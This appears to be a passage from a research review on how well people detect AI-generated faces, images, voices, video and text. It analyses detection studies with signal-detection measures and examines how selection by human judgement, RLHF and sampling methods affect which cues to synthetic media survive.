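Diel and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 0.64, which they convert to a 39% chance of detecting a fake (0.64 divided by 1.64) and call "worse than chance". Even if this conversion is right, it does not show that people do worse than guessing. A judge who catches 39% of fakes and wrongly rejects 28% of real items is right 55.5% of the time and has a d′ of 0.30. This judge can tell the two apart a little but tends to say "real". Stockner and colleagues found the same pattern with faces, as people judged real ones more accurately than fakes.

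People detect fakes better with help. In 15 results where people had training with feedback, advice from an AI detector or fakes with exaggerated distortions, Diel and colleagues found an average of 65.1%, with an interval from 55.2% to 74.5%. The gain was clearest for video. Stockner and colleagues put accuracy with help at 62.2% for faces. However, Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed research up to December 2023 and found that such measures had mixed results and that studies scored detection too differently to compare easily. Diel and colleagues' average also combines training, which can teach people cues to use on their own, with detector advice, which people can follow without noticing anything themselves.

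### Images

Das, writing for the research group Epoch AI, reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that Americans recognise images from early versions of Midjourney, a commercial generator, about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. If these figures are accuracies on equal numbers of real and AI images, and people favour neither answer, then d′, a measure of how well people tell the two apart, fell from 1.1 to 0.2. If they are instead the shares of AI images caught, 54% is close to chance only if people also call about half of real photographs fake.

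The largest data set comes from Microsoft. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 players of an online quiz. Players were right 62% of the time. They did best on portraits and struggled with natural and urban landscapes. Some of the hardest pictures were real photographs with odd lighting, according to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025).

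Portraits can be much harder than that. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested 165 people on pictures of men and women, half of them from version 7 of Midjourney. Accuracy was 53.8%, with a standard error of one percentage point. Despite the title, that is nearly four standard errors above chance, although repeat players and a pool of only 120 images make the result less certain than the standard error suggests. The ability is still tiny, with a d′ of about 0.2. Accuracy also varied widely between pictures, with 87% on some and 26% on others.

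Pavão ran each prompt several times and hand-picked the most realistic results, so the 53.8% applies to Midjourney's best portraits. Researchers in Sydney also removed AI faces with obvious flaws before their test. UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) reports that people with average face-recognition ability did only slightly better than chance, and that people with exceptional ability did only slightly better than the average group.

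### Voices, video and text

Synthetic voices are somewhat easier to detect. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, asked 300 people whether recordings were real. They correctly judged 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, both clearly above chance, and did better with longer and unscripted clips. People did much worse when asked whether a clone and a real recording came from the same person. They said yes about 80% of the time, so a clone can be a good likeness and still sound artificial.

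The listeners in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025) did not know the speakers either, and the paper notes that someone who knows a voice well may notice what a stranger misses. This matters for fraud, where the target is often a relative of the person being imitated, though the relative may hear only a few seconds of the voice on a bad line.

How well people detect synthetic video can depend more on the choice of clips than on the year. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people labelled 20 clips each and were right 75.3% of the time. They did best on clips with an obvious change of style and worse on those with subtle edits. In *Synthetic Realities* (2025), Sarfraz, Karim and Kim found that 87 people were right 60% of the time. Viewers caught 79% of clips animated from a still image, 49% of those in which a model had extended the edges of real footage, and 43% of those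 made from a text prompt with Veo 3. But each technique used a different generator, which may explain the gap.

In the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers called 57% of the fakes and 36% of the real clips AI-generated. That is less than half of all clips, which suggests a bias towards assuming that videos are real, although the paper reports the opposite bias. The 43% detection rate for text-to-video clips is not worse than guessing, because it is slightly higher than the 36% rate at which the same viewers called real clips AI-generated.

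The same problem affects *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), subtitled "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore". The team collected silent five-second clips of people speaking in public and made matching fakes with seven recent generators. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly from technical universities, caught 52.6% of the fakes, which the team calls barely above chance. But the volunteers called only 24% of the real clips fake, which gives a d′ of 0.77. They could tell real clips from fakes about as well as the viewers in the study by Xue and colleagues, though they were more reluctant to say "fake".

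When the model LTX 2.3 animated the first frame of a real clip, viewers called the result fake 25.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as they did real footage. Shykula and colleagues point out that this is the rate to expect for a fake with no visible flaws. At the other extreme, viewers caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine.

| Study | Items | Real items called real | Fakes called fake | d′ |
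|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | StyleGAN faces, small, 2019 | 60.7% | 37.8% | −0.04 |
| Pavão | Hand-picked portraits | 55.8% | 51.8% | 0.19 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Video, three techniques | 64% | 57% | 0.53 |
| Barrington and colleagues | Voice clones | 67.4% | 60.8% | 0.73 |
| Shykula and colleagues | Video, public speaking | 76.0% | 52.6% | 0.77 |

The d′ values in the table are approximate because they come from the average rates. If the studies were ranked by the share of fakes caught instead of d′, the one in the last row would rank below the two directly above it.

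It is unclear whether looking longer helps. Pavão found that quick answers were close to random and that accuracy rose with viewing time. In the *DF26* study, correct answers were faster, with a median of 6.5 seconds compared with 8.7 for wrong answers. People who choose their own viewing time look longer both when they are careful and when an item is hard, so these figures do not separate the effect of viewing time from the effect of difficulty.

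Text has the lowest average detection accuracy in the pooled evidence, at 52.0%. Pavão cites studies in which people did only slightly better than guessing, including a 2025 test by Fiedler and Döpke that used excerpts from German theses. This is plausible because a short generated sentence may be identical to one a person wrote, so readers have to rely on style and content over a longer passage. These studies test only whether people notice that a text was generated, not whether they notice false content.

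### What the fall in detection can prove

The decline that Das reports is probably real, but comparisons between separate studies are weak evidence for it. People performed at chance on StyleGAN's small faces in 2019, but Zhou and colleagues measured an error rate of only 27.6% on larger, sharper faces from the same type of model. *Human vs. AI* (2024) cites earlier image studies with average accuracies of 49% and 61%, the first of which is lower than the 54% for models released since 2025. Sarfraz and colleagues cite 2020 work by Korshunov and Marcel in which good fakes fooled untrained viewers in 75.5% of cases. TechSpot reports that the most convincing fakes in Microsoft's quiz came from GANs, an older technique.

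The studies also differ in their participants and instructions. Zhou and colleagues paid viewers for each correct answer, told them that half the images were fake and admitted only those who had identified 65% of both real and fake images in a qualifying test. Shykula and colleagues used unpaid volunteers and didn't tell them what proportion was fake. That proportion can change accuracy substantially. The suspicious judge in the earlier table of hit rates, who is right 60% of the time on a balanced set, would be right 78% of the time if four items in five were fake.

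*DF26* offers a better comparison, because each volunteer also judged clips from two other collections, CelebDF++ and DeepSpeak v2, in the same session. All clips were silent and five seconds long. Viewers caught 74.5% of the fakes in CelebDF++ and 69.8% in DeepSpeak v2, but only 52.6% of the new ones, while their accuracy on real clips was about the same for all three. The corresponding d′ values were about 1.35, 1.13 and 0.77. However, the fakes differed in kind as well as quality, since the other collections consist largely of altered faces and talking heads, while the new fakes are generated scenes. Some of the face-swapping programs in CelebDF++ also fooled people more often than most of the new generators did. For example, viewers caught only 41.7% of the fakes made with HifiFace.

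Even a well-measured fall in people's ability to detect synthetic media would not show that anyone had selected outputs by human judgement, because generators learn mainly by imitating real images and recordings. If a generator imitated them perfectly, d′ would be zero for every possible judge, including people who had never rejected an output. Roca and colleagues, quoted in PetaPixel, make the related point that a model's architecture "only determines how successful a model is at mimicking a training set".

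Zhou and colleagues tested StyleGAN at three stages of its training, and viewers' error rate rose from 29.5% to 45.9% and then to 50.3%. No person judged the images during training. The only feedback came from a second network that learned to distinguish generated images from real ones.

Automatically leaving out unusual outputs can also make fakes harder to detect. StyleGAN turns random numbers into faces, and a technique called truncation keeps those numbers close to their average, which avoids the strangest results but reduces variety. On the larger faces, truncation raised people's error rate from 19.0% to 27.6%.

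Human preference may not favour the fakes that are hardest to detect. Shykula and colleagues list ratings for their generators from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of outputs. Among clips made from text prompts, viewers found those from the highest-rated generator, Grok Imagine, easiest to detect and those from the lowest-rated, HunyuanVideo 1.5, hardest, detecting 42.7% of them. The evidence is weak because it covers only seven generators, with about a hundred answers for each, and the votes were not about clips of public speaking. But people may prefer polished, dramatic video to the flat look of an ordinary interview, which could explain the result.

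Human selection affected some of these results because the researchers chose which outputs to test. Pavão kept the most realistic portraits, and the designers who worked with Sarfraz and colleagues made several clips for each condition and kept the best. Neither study tested the rejected outputs on viewers, so neither can separate the effect of selection from the quality of the generator.

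## Experiments that selected outputs by human judgement

In some experiments, people, or a model that predicted their judgements, chose which texts, pictures, sounds or patterns to keep. The generator could not pass by being truthful in any of them, so they can show how selection removes cues to deception, but not how often it corrects errors.

### Profiles chosen for seeming human

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people in six experiments whether short self-descriptions came from a person or an AI. The 7,600 texts resembled profiles on Airbnb, the dating site OkCupid and the freelancing site Guru. The AI texts came from versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 fine-tuned on real profiles. In the three main experiments, readers were right only 50% to 52% of the time. Neither a bonus for accuracy nor immediate right-or-wrong feedback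 on each answer improved their accuracy.

The readers still agreed with each other slightly more often than chance would produce, so they must have shared some cues, but those cues didn't help them identify AI texts. To find the cues, the team measured about 180 features of the texts, such as pronouns and word length. Another 1,300 people marked texts that seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. The team then tested which features made readers suspect an AI and which were associated with AI authorship. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that the feature pointed towards AI, and one below 1 means that it pointed towards a person.

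| Cue | Readers' verdict | Actual source |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive content | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Grammatical problems | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Family words | 0.91 | 1.01 |

Repetition helped distinguish AI texts from human ones, but readers relied on it only weakly. Grammatical problems, rare word pairs and long words made readers suspect an AI, even though all three were more common in human texts. First-person pronouns and words about family made a text seem human but had no detectable relationship to its source. When readers explained their judgements, they cited grammatical errors as a sign of AI in 7% of their reasons and as a sign of a human writer in 5%.

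The AI texts contained visible faults that readers failed to use when judging the source. Jakesch and colleagues tried a simple rule that called a text AI-generated if at least a third of the people labelling it had marked it as nonsensical or repetitive. The rule was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for readers asked directly about the source. The rule had a slight advantage because it pooled the opinions of two or three labellers, while each reader judged alone.

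The team then used the readers' verdicts to select new texts. They trained two classifiers to predict whether a reader would think a profile was human-written. One used the measured features, and the other, a small language model, used the text itself. Each predicted only about 58% of individual verdicts correctly. The team generated many new profiles, kept the 20% that the classifiers rated most likely to pass as human-written, and showed a random sample of these to new readers.

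Readers rated 65.7% of the selected AI profiles as human, compared with 51.6% of the unselected ones and 51.7% of the human-written profiles. These percentages give a d′ of about zero for unselected profiles and −0.36 for selected ones. On the freelancing site, where the team combined the two classifiers, readers rated 71% of the selected profiles as human.

This took one round of selection. The language models stayed the same, and the classifiers did the job that a reward model does in RLHF. The selection was also mild, since keeping the top fifth moves the distribution of outputs a distance of log 5, or 1.6, far less than Stiennon and colleagues' RLHF models moved.

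A profile can pass as human more often because it has lost a valid cue or because it has gained a misleading one. One of the selected freelancer profiles begins "I am a mother of three and a grandmother of two", the kind of family detail that readers wrongly took as a sign of a human author. The same profile uses "very" four times in its last three sentences, so it keeps some of the repetition that actually distinguished AI texts. One example is not enough to establish how often this happened, and the labellers marked only the texts from the main experiments. But selecting profiles that have gained misleading cues can leave valid cues in place for readers who know to look for them.

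### Poems

Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, tested one round of direct human selection. They compared human poems with GPT-2 poems that were either picked at random or chosen by people as the best. According to the literature review in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry, the two conditions differed only slightly in quality ratings and in how well people could tell the GPT-2 poems from human ones. One possible reason is that the best poem is not always the one most likely to seem human, whereas Jakesch and colleagues' classifiers selected directly for seeming human.

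*Creating a digital poet* (Tohar, Hayat and Leshem, 2026) describes a much longer effort, a seven-month workshop in which the researchers gave GPT-4 a poetic principle in each session, criticised its drafts and had it revise them. They used only prompts and did not retrain the model. Fifty humanities students and graduates then judged 52% of the model's poems and 54% of poems by established poets to be written by humans. These readers never saw poems from before the workshop, which might have passed as human just as often, so we can't tell whether the workshop made a difference.

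The test was also small, with 150 judgements of each kind, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 14 points in the model's favour to 18 points against it. The model's one known weakness after the workshop was that it could not reliably keep to rhyme and metre, which readers cannot detect in free verse.

### Images chosen for passing at first glance

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement of human selection. The researchers made more than 3,000 images with Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. They kept 450 that did not look AI-generated at first glance and put them on a public website with 149 real photographs. Visitors correctly identified 76% of the AI images and 74% of the photographs, a d′ of about 1.35. That is well above most of the results in the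 previous section, even though the researchers had tried to pick difficult images. Their selection was far from perfect, since accuracy on the images they kept ranged from 32% to 99%.

To measure the effect of selection, the team took 39 of the selected images, spread across the range of difficulty, and generated at least 11 new images from each one's prompt. They used all 482 new images, with no human selection. The prompts, generators and real photographs stayed the same, although the new images went online later and so were seen by different visitors.

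In 35 of the 39 cases, the chosen image was harder to detect than the average new image from its prompt, and in 18 it was harder than every new image. Overall, the chosen images were harder to detect than 84% of the new ones. For one Stable Diffusion prompt, visitors detected the chosen image 37% of the time and each of the 12 new images between 42% and 83% of the time. Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* (2025), an account of the research from the lead researcher's university, says people were "much more accurate" on the unselected images.

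Kamali and colleagues group the chosen images by how accurately people judged them, and report the gap in accuracy between chosen and unselected images for each group. They don't report an average for each set, but adding each gap to the midpoint of its group gives a rough estimate of accuracy on the unselected images.

| Accuracy on the chosen image | Gap in percentage points | Estimated accuracy on unselected images |
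|---|---|---|
| 30–50% | 31 | 71% |
| 50–60% | 23 | 78% |
| 60–70% | 11 | 76% |
| 70–80% | 8 | 83% |
| Above 80% | 4 | 89% |

Chance explains part of this pattern. An image that very few people catch is unusual for its prompt, so new images from the same prompt will tend to be easier to catch even if nobody selected the first one. The 31-point gap in the top row is therefore larger than the effect of the researchers' selection. In the bottom row, chance should have the opposite effect, because the chosen images were unusually easy to catch and new ones should tend to be harder. The new images were still 4 points easier, which is good evidence that the researchers' choices made a difference.

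The 84% figure is also about what one would expect if the team chose skilfully. They made roughly seven images for each one they kept. If they had always kept the hardest of seven from the same prompt, it would on average have been harder than seven-eighths of new images, or 87.5%. But the team also refined their prompts as they worked, and the 39 images may include a disproportionate number of difficult ones. Still, a few people's first impressions seem able to predict fairly well what thousands of others will miss.

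The gain from selection also varied by generator, from 7.8 points for Midjourney to 16.9 for Stable Diffusion and 19.0 for Firefly. Kamali and colleagues noticed that Midjourney's images often had a polished style that was hard to get rid of. Selection can do little about a flaw that nearly every output shares, which may explain part of the difference.

### Which flaws survived the choosing

Kamali and colleagues dropped every image that people identified correctly more than 90% of the time, which removed 68 AI images and four photographs. If they had kept the 68 AI images, average accuracy on the selected AI images would have been about 79% instead of 76%. The dropped AI images were the clearest failures of selection, so leaving them out while counting all 482 unselected images makes selection look more effective than it was.

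Many of the chosen images fooled viewers at a glance but not when they looked longer. The website varied how long each image stayed on the screen. Accuracy on AI images was 72% at one second, 77% at five, 80% at ten and 82% at twenty. Accuracy on real photographs also rose from 72% to 77% over the first five seconds, then levelled off. For one AI image, accuracy rose from 27% at one second to 70% at twenty.

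This pattern is expected if the researchers removed the flaws they noticed at first glance. But a longer look probably helps with unselected images too, and without results by display time for those images, it is unclear how much of the pattern comes from the selection.

The team also catalogued the flaws in the 218 AI images that people identified as AI-generated less than 80% of the time. Of these, 58.7% had functional flaws, such as slack guitar strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket, 51.4% had anatomical flaws, such as malformed fingers, and 39.0% had stylistic flaws, such as waxy skin. Only 9.2% had violations of physics, such as impossible shadows, and 5.5% showed socially or culturally implausible scenes.

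Functional flaws were the most common in these images, but visitors mentioned them much less often than anatomical ones. In GPT-3.5's analysis of about 35,000 comments, 61% mentioned anatomy and 21% mentioned function. People therefore seem to look at hands and faces more than at straps and strings, which would make functional flaws more likely to remain in the images they select. The comparison may exaggerate this because visitors also commented on easier images that the catalogue left out, and anatomical flaws may be more common in those.

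Functional flaws also took longer to see. When viewing time increased from one second to unlimited, accuracy rose by 18 points for images with functional flaws, compared with 11 points for images with anatomical or stylistic flaws. With one second to look, people caught only 55% of the images with functional flaws, not much better than chance.

Selection can also favour pictures with fewer details to check. Stable Diffusion was so poor at groups of people that 75% of its images in the study were portraits, compared with 30% for Midjourney and Firefly. A portrait usually has a simple pose and a blurred background, which leaves fewer places for flaws to appear. Among all the AI images, 16% of portraits were in the hardest tenth to detect, but only 3% of posed groups were. A generator selected for how often its images pass as real could improve its pass rate by making more portraits, without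 getting better at drawing groups.

Kamali and colleagues concluded that the need for human selection limits how many convincing fakes people can produce. Matthew Groh, who led the research, told Kellogg Insight that he did not expect "a deluge of photorealistic images happening in 2025". That was a reasonable conclusion given the generators of 2024. But if people now recognise images from recent models only 54% of the time, as Das reports, human selection may do much less to make fakes convincing than it did then.

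### Voices trained on listeners' verdicts

In the studies of profiles and images, people judged which finished outputs to keep. *HumanGAN* (Fujii, Saito and colleagues, 2019) used people's judgements to train the generator itself. It replaced the GAN's discriminator, the network that evaluates the generator's outputs, with people recruited online, who listened to synthetic recordings of the Japanese vowel "a".

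A generator can learn from a network by calculating how small changes to an output would alter the network's verdict. With people, the team had to estimate this by asking. They took a generated sound x, made a small random change Δx, and played listeners two versions, x + Δx and x − Δx. Listeners said on a five-point scale which sounded more natural, and the team converted each answer to a number ΔD between −1 and 1. The direction in which to improve the sound was then approximately

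(1 / 2σR) Σ ΔD · Δx,

where σ is the typical size of the changes and R is the number of comparisons for each sound. If listeners prefer x + Δx, the sum moves the sound in that direction, and if they prefer x − Δx, it moves the sound the other way.

The team ran four rounds with 100 sounds each and five comparisons per sound, or 2,000 comparisons. The tiny generator controlled only two numbers, which described the main ways the vowel varies between speakers. Pitch and everything else stayed the same. After training, listeners rated the sounds as more natural, including sounds made from random inputs not used in training. The listeners' judgements had therefore changed the generator's output in general, rather than only filtering the sounds it produced.

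However, they had not necessarily made it more like real speech. The team also asked 96 listeners to rate sounds from across the full range of the two numbers, and the listeners accepted a wider range of voices as natural than the team found in recordings of 199 women. An ordinary GAN learns to stay within the range of its real examples because its discriminator can penalise anything outside it. Training on listeners' ratings has no such limit because real recordings play no part in the score. It removes the differences that listeners dislike, but a voice can still get the highest score while differing from every real speaker in the recordings.

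Listeners judged how natural a one-second vowel sounded and never had to tell real recordings from synthetic ones, so the experiment gives no d′. The method needed a good starting point, because if every sound is far from anything a listener would accept, small changes make no audible difference and the generator has nothing to learn from. Fujii and colleagues therefore kept drawing new random starting networks until they found one whose sounds were already in the better-rated range.

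*HumanACGAN* (2021), a later version, also had people judge how acceptable each sound was as an example of its class, such as a particular speech sound. A synthetic sound can pass that test without deception, because a vowel that people hear as "a" does work as an "a", though it would still be false to claim that a human voice produced it.

### Camouflage under human search

The longest runs of selection by human judges come from biology, where researchers study camouflage by letting artificial prey evolve while people hunt for it on a screen. Hancock and Troscianko (2022), in *CamoEvo*, gave each of nine volunteers a separate starting set of 24 patterned triangles. The triangles were hidden one per photograph in leaf litter, scrubland or spring vegetation, and the volunteer had up to 15 seconds to click on each.

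After each round, the one-third of triangles that took longest to find survived and bred. Their offspring had a random mix of their parents' colours and patterns, with some mutations. This continued for 15 generations. The triangles' shape and size never changed, and every photograph contained one.

Over the generations, volunteers took longer to find the triangles on all three backgrounds, though their camouflage improved most slowly on vegetation. The triangles' average colour and brightness moved closer to their surroundings, and their patterns broke up their outlines more. Other cues disappeared only on some backgrounds. For example, the contrast between light and dark within the triangles came to match the surroundings better on leaf litter, but not clearly elsewhere. Practice should have made the volunteers faster, so the camouflage probably improved more than the search times suggest.

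This experiment had no comparison group in which the survivors were chosen at random. A follow-up, *Adapting genetic algorithms for artificial evolution of visual patterns* (Briolat, Hancock and Troscianko, 2024), included one, and its results were less consistent. Twelve volunteers each searched for one set of targets over 16 generations. Each photograph contained four targets, and the two found last survived. Half of the sets began with colours close to the background, and the other half with a much wider range of colours.

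The sets that started close to the background became harder to find, and they matched its colour and brightness better than the randomly selected sets did. The sets with the wider range of colours showed no consistent improvement over random selection, and some became more conspicuous. Human search therefore improved camouflage only when the targets were already fairly well hidden, which resembles the problem Fujii and colleagues had with their starting network.

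Briolat and colleagues think the wider-range sets failed to improve because "participant learning outstripped target evolution". They suspect that showing four targets at once changed how people learned, since the 2022 experiment used a similarly wide range of colours and still produced better camouflage. If they are right, selecting fakes by human judgement does not always make them harder to detect, because the judges may improve faster than the fakes do.

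But these volunteers had unusually good conditions for learning. They knew that every photograph contained targets, and each successful click showed them what a target looked like. A rater who approves a convincing wrong answer usually doesn't find out it was wrong. Even feedback may not be enough over a short session. Jakesch and colleagues told some readers whether each answer was right, and those readers did no better, though they saw only 12 profiles each.

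## Cues that remain after ordinary judges are fooled

Fakes that fool an ordinary judge may have lost all their cues, or only the ones that judge uses. Showing the same fakes to a different kind of judge can help tell which. Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) did this in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, giving GPT-2 texts to both people and a computer program.

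They compared three ways of choosing the model's words. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Untruncated sampling draws from the whole vocabulary according to those probabilities. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens, here 40. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 96%, so the group is larger when more words would fit.

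For each method, the team trained a classifier on up to 250,000 GPT-2 texts and as many human-written web texts. The human judges were university students who had first worked through ten examples as a group. The table shows how often the classifiers and the students were right about excerpts of 192 tokens. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Sampling method | Classifier | People |
|---|---|---|
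| Top-k | 88% | 64% |
| Nucleus | 81% | 77% |
| Untruncated | 79% | 71% |

Top-k texts were the hardest for people to detect and the easiest for the classifier. Unlikely words cause many of the mistakes that readers notice. Suppose that 2% of the probability at each step belongs to words that make no sense in context. Each is rare, but 98% of 192-token excerpts would contain at least one. Top-k sampling excludes most of these words, which prevents the mistakes they cause.

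Top-k sampling also removes unusual words that a person might well have used. When GPT-2 chose its first token this way, 80% of the probability fell on the 500 most common tokens. In human writing, the same share was spread over at least 1,100 tokens. Readers don't notice that rare words are missing, but a program can detect this by counting tokens. A simple classifier that looked only at how often each token appeared, not their order, correctly classified 79% of the top-k excerpts, compared with 60% for nucleus sampling and 59% for untruncated sampling.

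According to Ippolito and colleagues, allowing more unlikely words makes generated text easier for people to detect but harder for machines. The human results fit this only loosely, because accuracy rises from 64% to 77% with nucleus sampling and then falls to 71% with no truncation. The students made only about 80 judgements of generated text for each method, so the fall may be due to chance.

The result also depended on the human judges and the classifier used. Paid crowd workers were right only about half the time, while the best students reached 85% or more. A classifier trained on text generated with top-k sampling scored 44% on text sampled without truncation, which is worse than guessing. It had learned to identify machine text by its lack of rare words, but the untruncated text contained many rare words.

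### Machine detectors since GPT-2

Detectors often measure perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) found that text from modern models still has systematically lower perplexity than human writing, meaning it is more predictable. The paper's classifiers were almost perfect on the kind of text they were trained on, but none performed well on both new models and new subjects.

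The best detectors now do much better than that. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested detectors on about 36,000 documents. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model given only a written instruction, each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Among 9,687 human documents, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the results barely favor its detector over Gemini.

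Models have quickly become better at judging who wrote a piece of prose. On a smaller sample, accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 in 2026. The models cited cues such as hedged claims and explicitly stated morals. Claude Opus 5.5 could name the company behind 98% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so AI text still carries enough cues to identify its maker, even though most readers do little better than chance at recognising it.

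Machine detectors also weaken when someone optimises text against them. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) found this with two commercial products in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. The cues detectors use do not carry over to every language. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a test on Kazakh, one widely available detector flagged 81% of the human-written passages as AI-generated.

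Even a perfect detector of AI text would not help a rater choose between a correct answer and a wrong one from the same chatbot, because both can have the same style.

### Cues that raters may have added

Several studies have found that training on human ratings makes text easier for machines to detect. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found that detectors flagged models' text more often after the training that turns them into assistants. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), a detector was right 97.3% of the time about text from a model without this training, and 100% of the time about text from versions trained on preferences or trained to reason at length. A handful of texts could account for that difference.

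Raters' word preferences may partly explain why some cues remain. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which people preferred texts containing words language models overuse. The paper suggests that evaluators who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. If so, RLHF would make those words more common, and anyone who knew about the overuse could use them as a cue.

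*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) also found that detectors tended to do better after RLHF when models followed general instructions. It suggests another possible cause, which is that the models had learned from text written by other models. This would leave a trace regardless of what the raters liked.

People may also stop liking a cue once they hear about it. "Delve" became notorious as a word ChatGPT overuses, and the experiments in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) suggest that evaluators may treat it differently from other overused words. Further selection by evaluators who dislike "delve" could remove it while leaving the less famous ones.

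### Faces that look too typical

Generated faces can be too typical, much as generated text is too predictable. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) showed White faces to 124 White American adults. Half the faces were photographs and half were generated by StyleGAN2. Participants judged 65.9% of the generated faces to be human but only 51.1% of the real ones, with an average d′ of −0.49. Those who made the most mistakes about generated faces tended to be the most confident.

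The researchers explain this with a theory in which each face is a point in a space of possible faces, with the average face at the centre. Real faces cluster around the centre but some lie far from it, whereas the generator seems to place its faces too close to the centre. About 69% of the faces it was trained on were White, which may be why the effect appears for White faces in particular. In data from an earlier experiment by Nightingale and Farid, people judged 69.5% of White generated faces to be human, compared with 52.2% of White real ones. For other faces, the figures were almost equal, at 50.5% and 51.3%.

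To find out which cues had misled viewers in the first experiment, Miller and colleagues asked 610 other people to rate the same faces on 14 qualities, without telling them that any were generated. The viewers had taken good proportions, familiarity and a forgettable appearance as signs of a real person, but all three were more typical of the generated faces. They correctly treated high attractiveness and symmetry as signs of a fake, but these cues had less influence on their verdicts. They did not use how distinctive or expressive a face was, although both were useful cues.

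The team then gave the average ratings to a machine-learning program, which classified 94% of the faces correctly. Jakesch and colleagues' rule for profiles, which also relied on features that people had marked, reached only 58.8%. The program had advantages over any single viewer, since it combined about 20 people's impressions of each quality and was trained on faces labelled by origin. But it classified the faces using only those people's ratings, so the faces that had fooled viewers still had visible cues.

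This was true even though the researchers had screened the generated faces for obvious flaws. Removing flaws can make a picture more convincing without making the face less typical.

The University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (2026) reports the same reversal in 126 adults aged 18 to 89, who had their brains scanned while they rated how real 80 faces looked. Both younger and older adults rated the generated faces as more real than the photographs, and the bias was stronger in older adults. Generated faces produced less activity in the anterior insula, a region that helps people notice things that may be important or suspicious. Activity there was similar in both age groups, so it does not explain why older people were more easily misled.

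Not every set of generated faces has this effect. Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, used faces from another source and cropped all the pictures to grey ovals without hair. Their 54 participants correctly identified about 65% of the real faces and about 65% of the generated ones. Most said they had looked at skin texture and other surface details. The photographs of real faces came from a research database, so differences in how the pictures were made may have helped participants tell the two apart.

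A memory test in the same study supports part of Miller and colleagues' explanation. Participants saw a set of faces and later had to pick each one out of a pair. They were right 65.5% of the time when both faces in the pair were generated and 74.8% when both were real. When one was generated and the other real, they were right 79.8% of the time if they had seen the generated face, but only 58.2% if they had seen the real one. They seem to have favoured the generated face whether or not they had seen it before, as one would expect if generated faces feel familiar.

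### What a score below chance means

A viewer who reads a cue backwards uses more information than one who guesses. If someone with a d′ of −0.49 reversed every answer, their d′ would be 0.49. Without a bias towards either answer, they would be right about 60% of the time.

The share of fakes that people catch does not by itself show whether they can tell fakes from real faces. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested typical observers and "super-recognizers", people with exceptional face-recognition ability, on faces generated by StyleGAN3. Without training, typical observers caught 31% of the fakes and super-recognizers caught 41%. Typical observers had a d′ of −0.49, meaning they called real faces fake more often than they called generated ones fake. Super-recognizers had a d′ of 0.02, meaning they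 could not tell the two apart. They caught fewer than half the fakes only because they leaned towards answering "real".

In a second, forced-choice experiment, typical observers picked out the fake 42% of the time, which was still worse than guessing. Super-recognizers did so 54% of the time, which was not clearly better than chance.

Other groups received about five minutes of training. They saw examples of flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and practiced on ten faces with feedback. On single faces, trained typical observers caught 51% of the fakes and trained super-recognizers caught 64%, with d′ values of −0.07 and 0.74. For typical observers, the training roughly cancelled the effect of the misleading cues but did not give them a usable skill.

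Super-recognizers gained no less from the training than other people did. They should have gained less if they had already been relying on such flaws, so Gray and colleagues infer that they use some other cue. That cue might be that generated faces are too average. In a study reported by Dolan (2026) in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*, the best face recognizers seemed to sense this without being aware of it.

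### Teaching people to use typicality

Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, tried to teach this cue to ordinary people. Their training drew attention to six qualities (distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness) without telling people how to use them. All 45 participants improved when tested on new faces. Their mean accuracy nearly doubled, and the best were almost perfect. A separate group that took the test twice without training showed that practice did not explain the gain. An online version of the training also worked.

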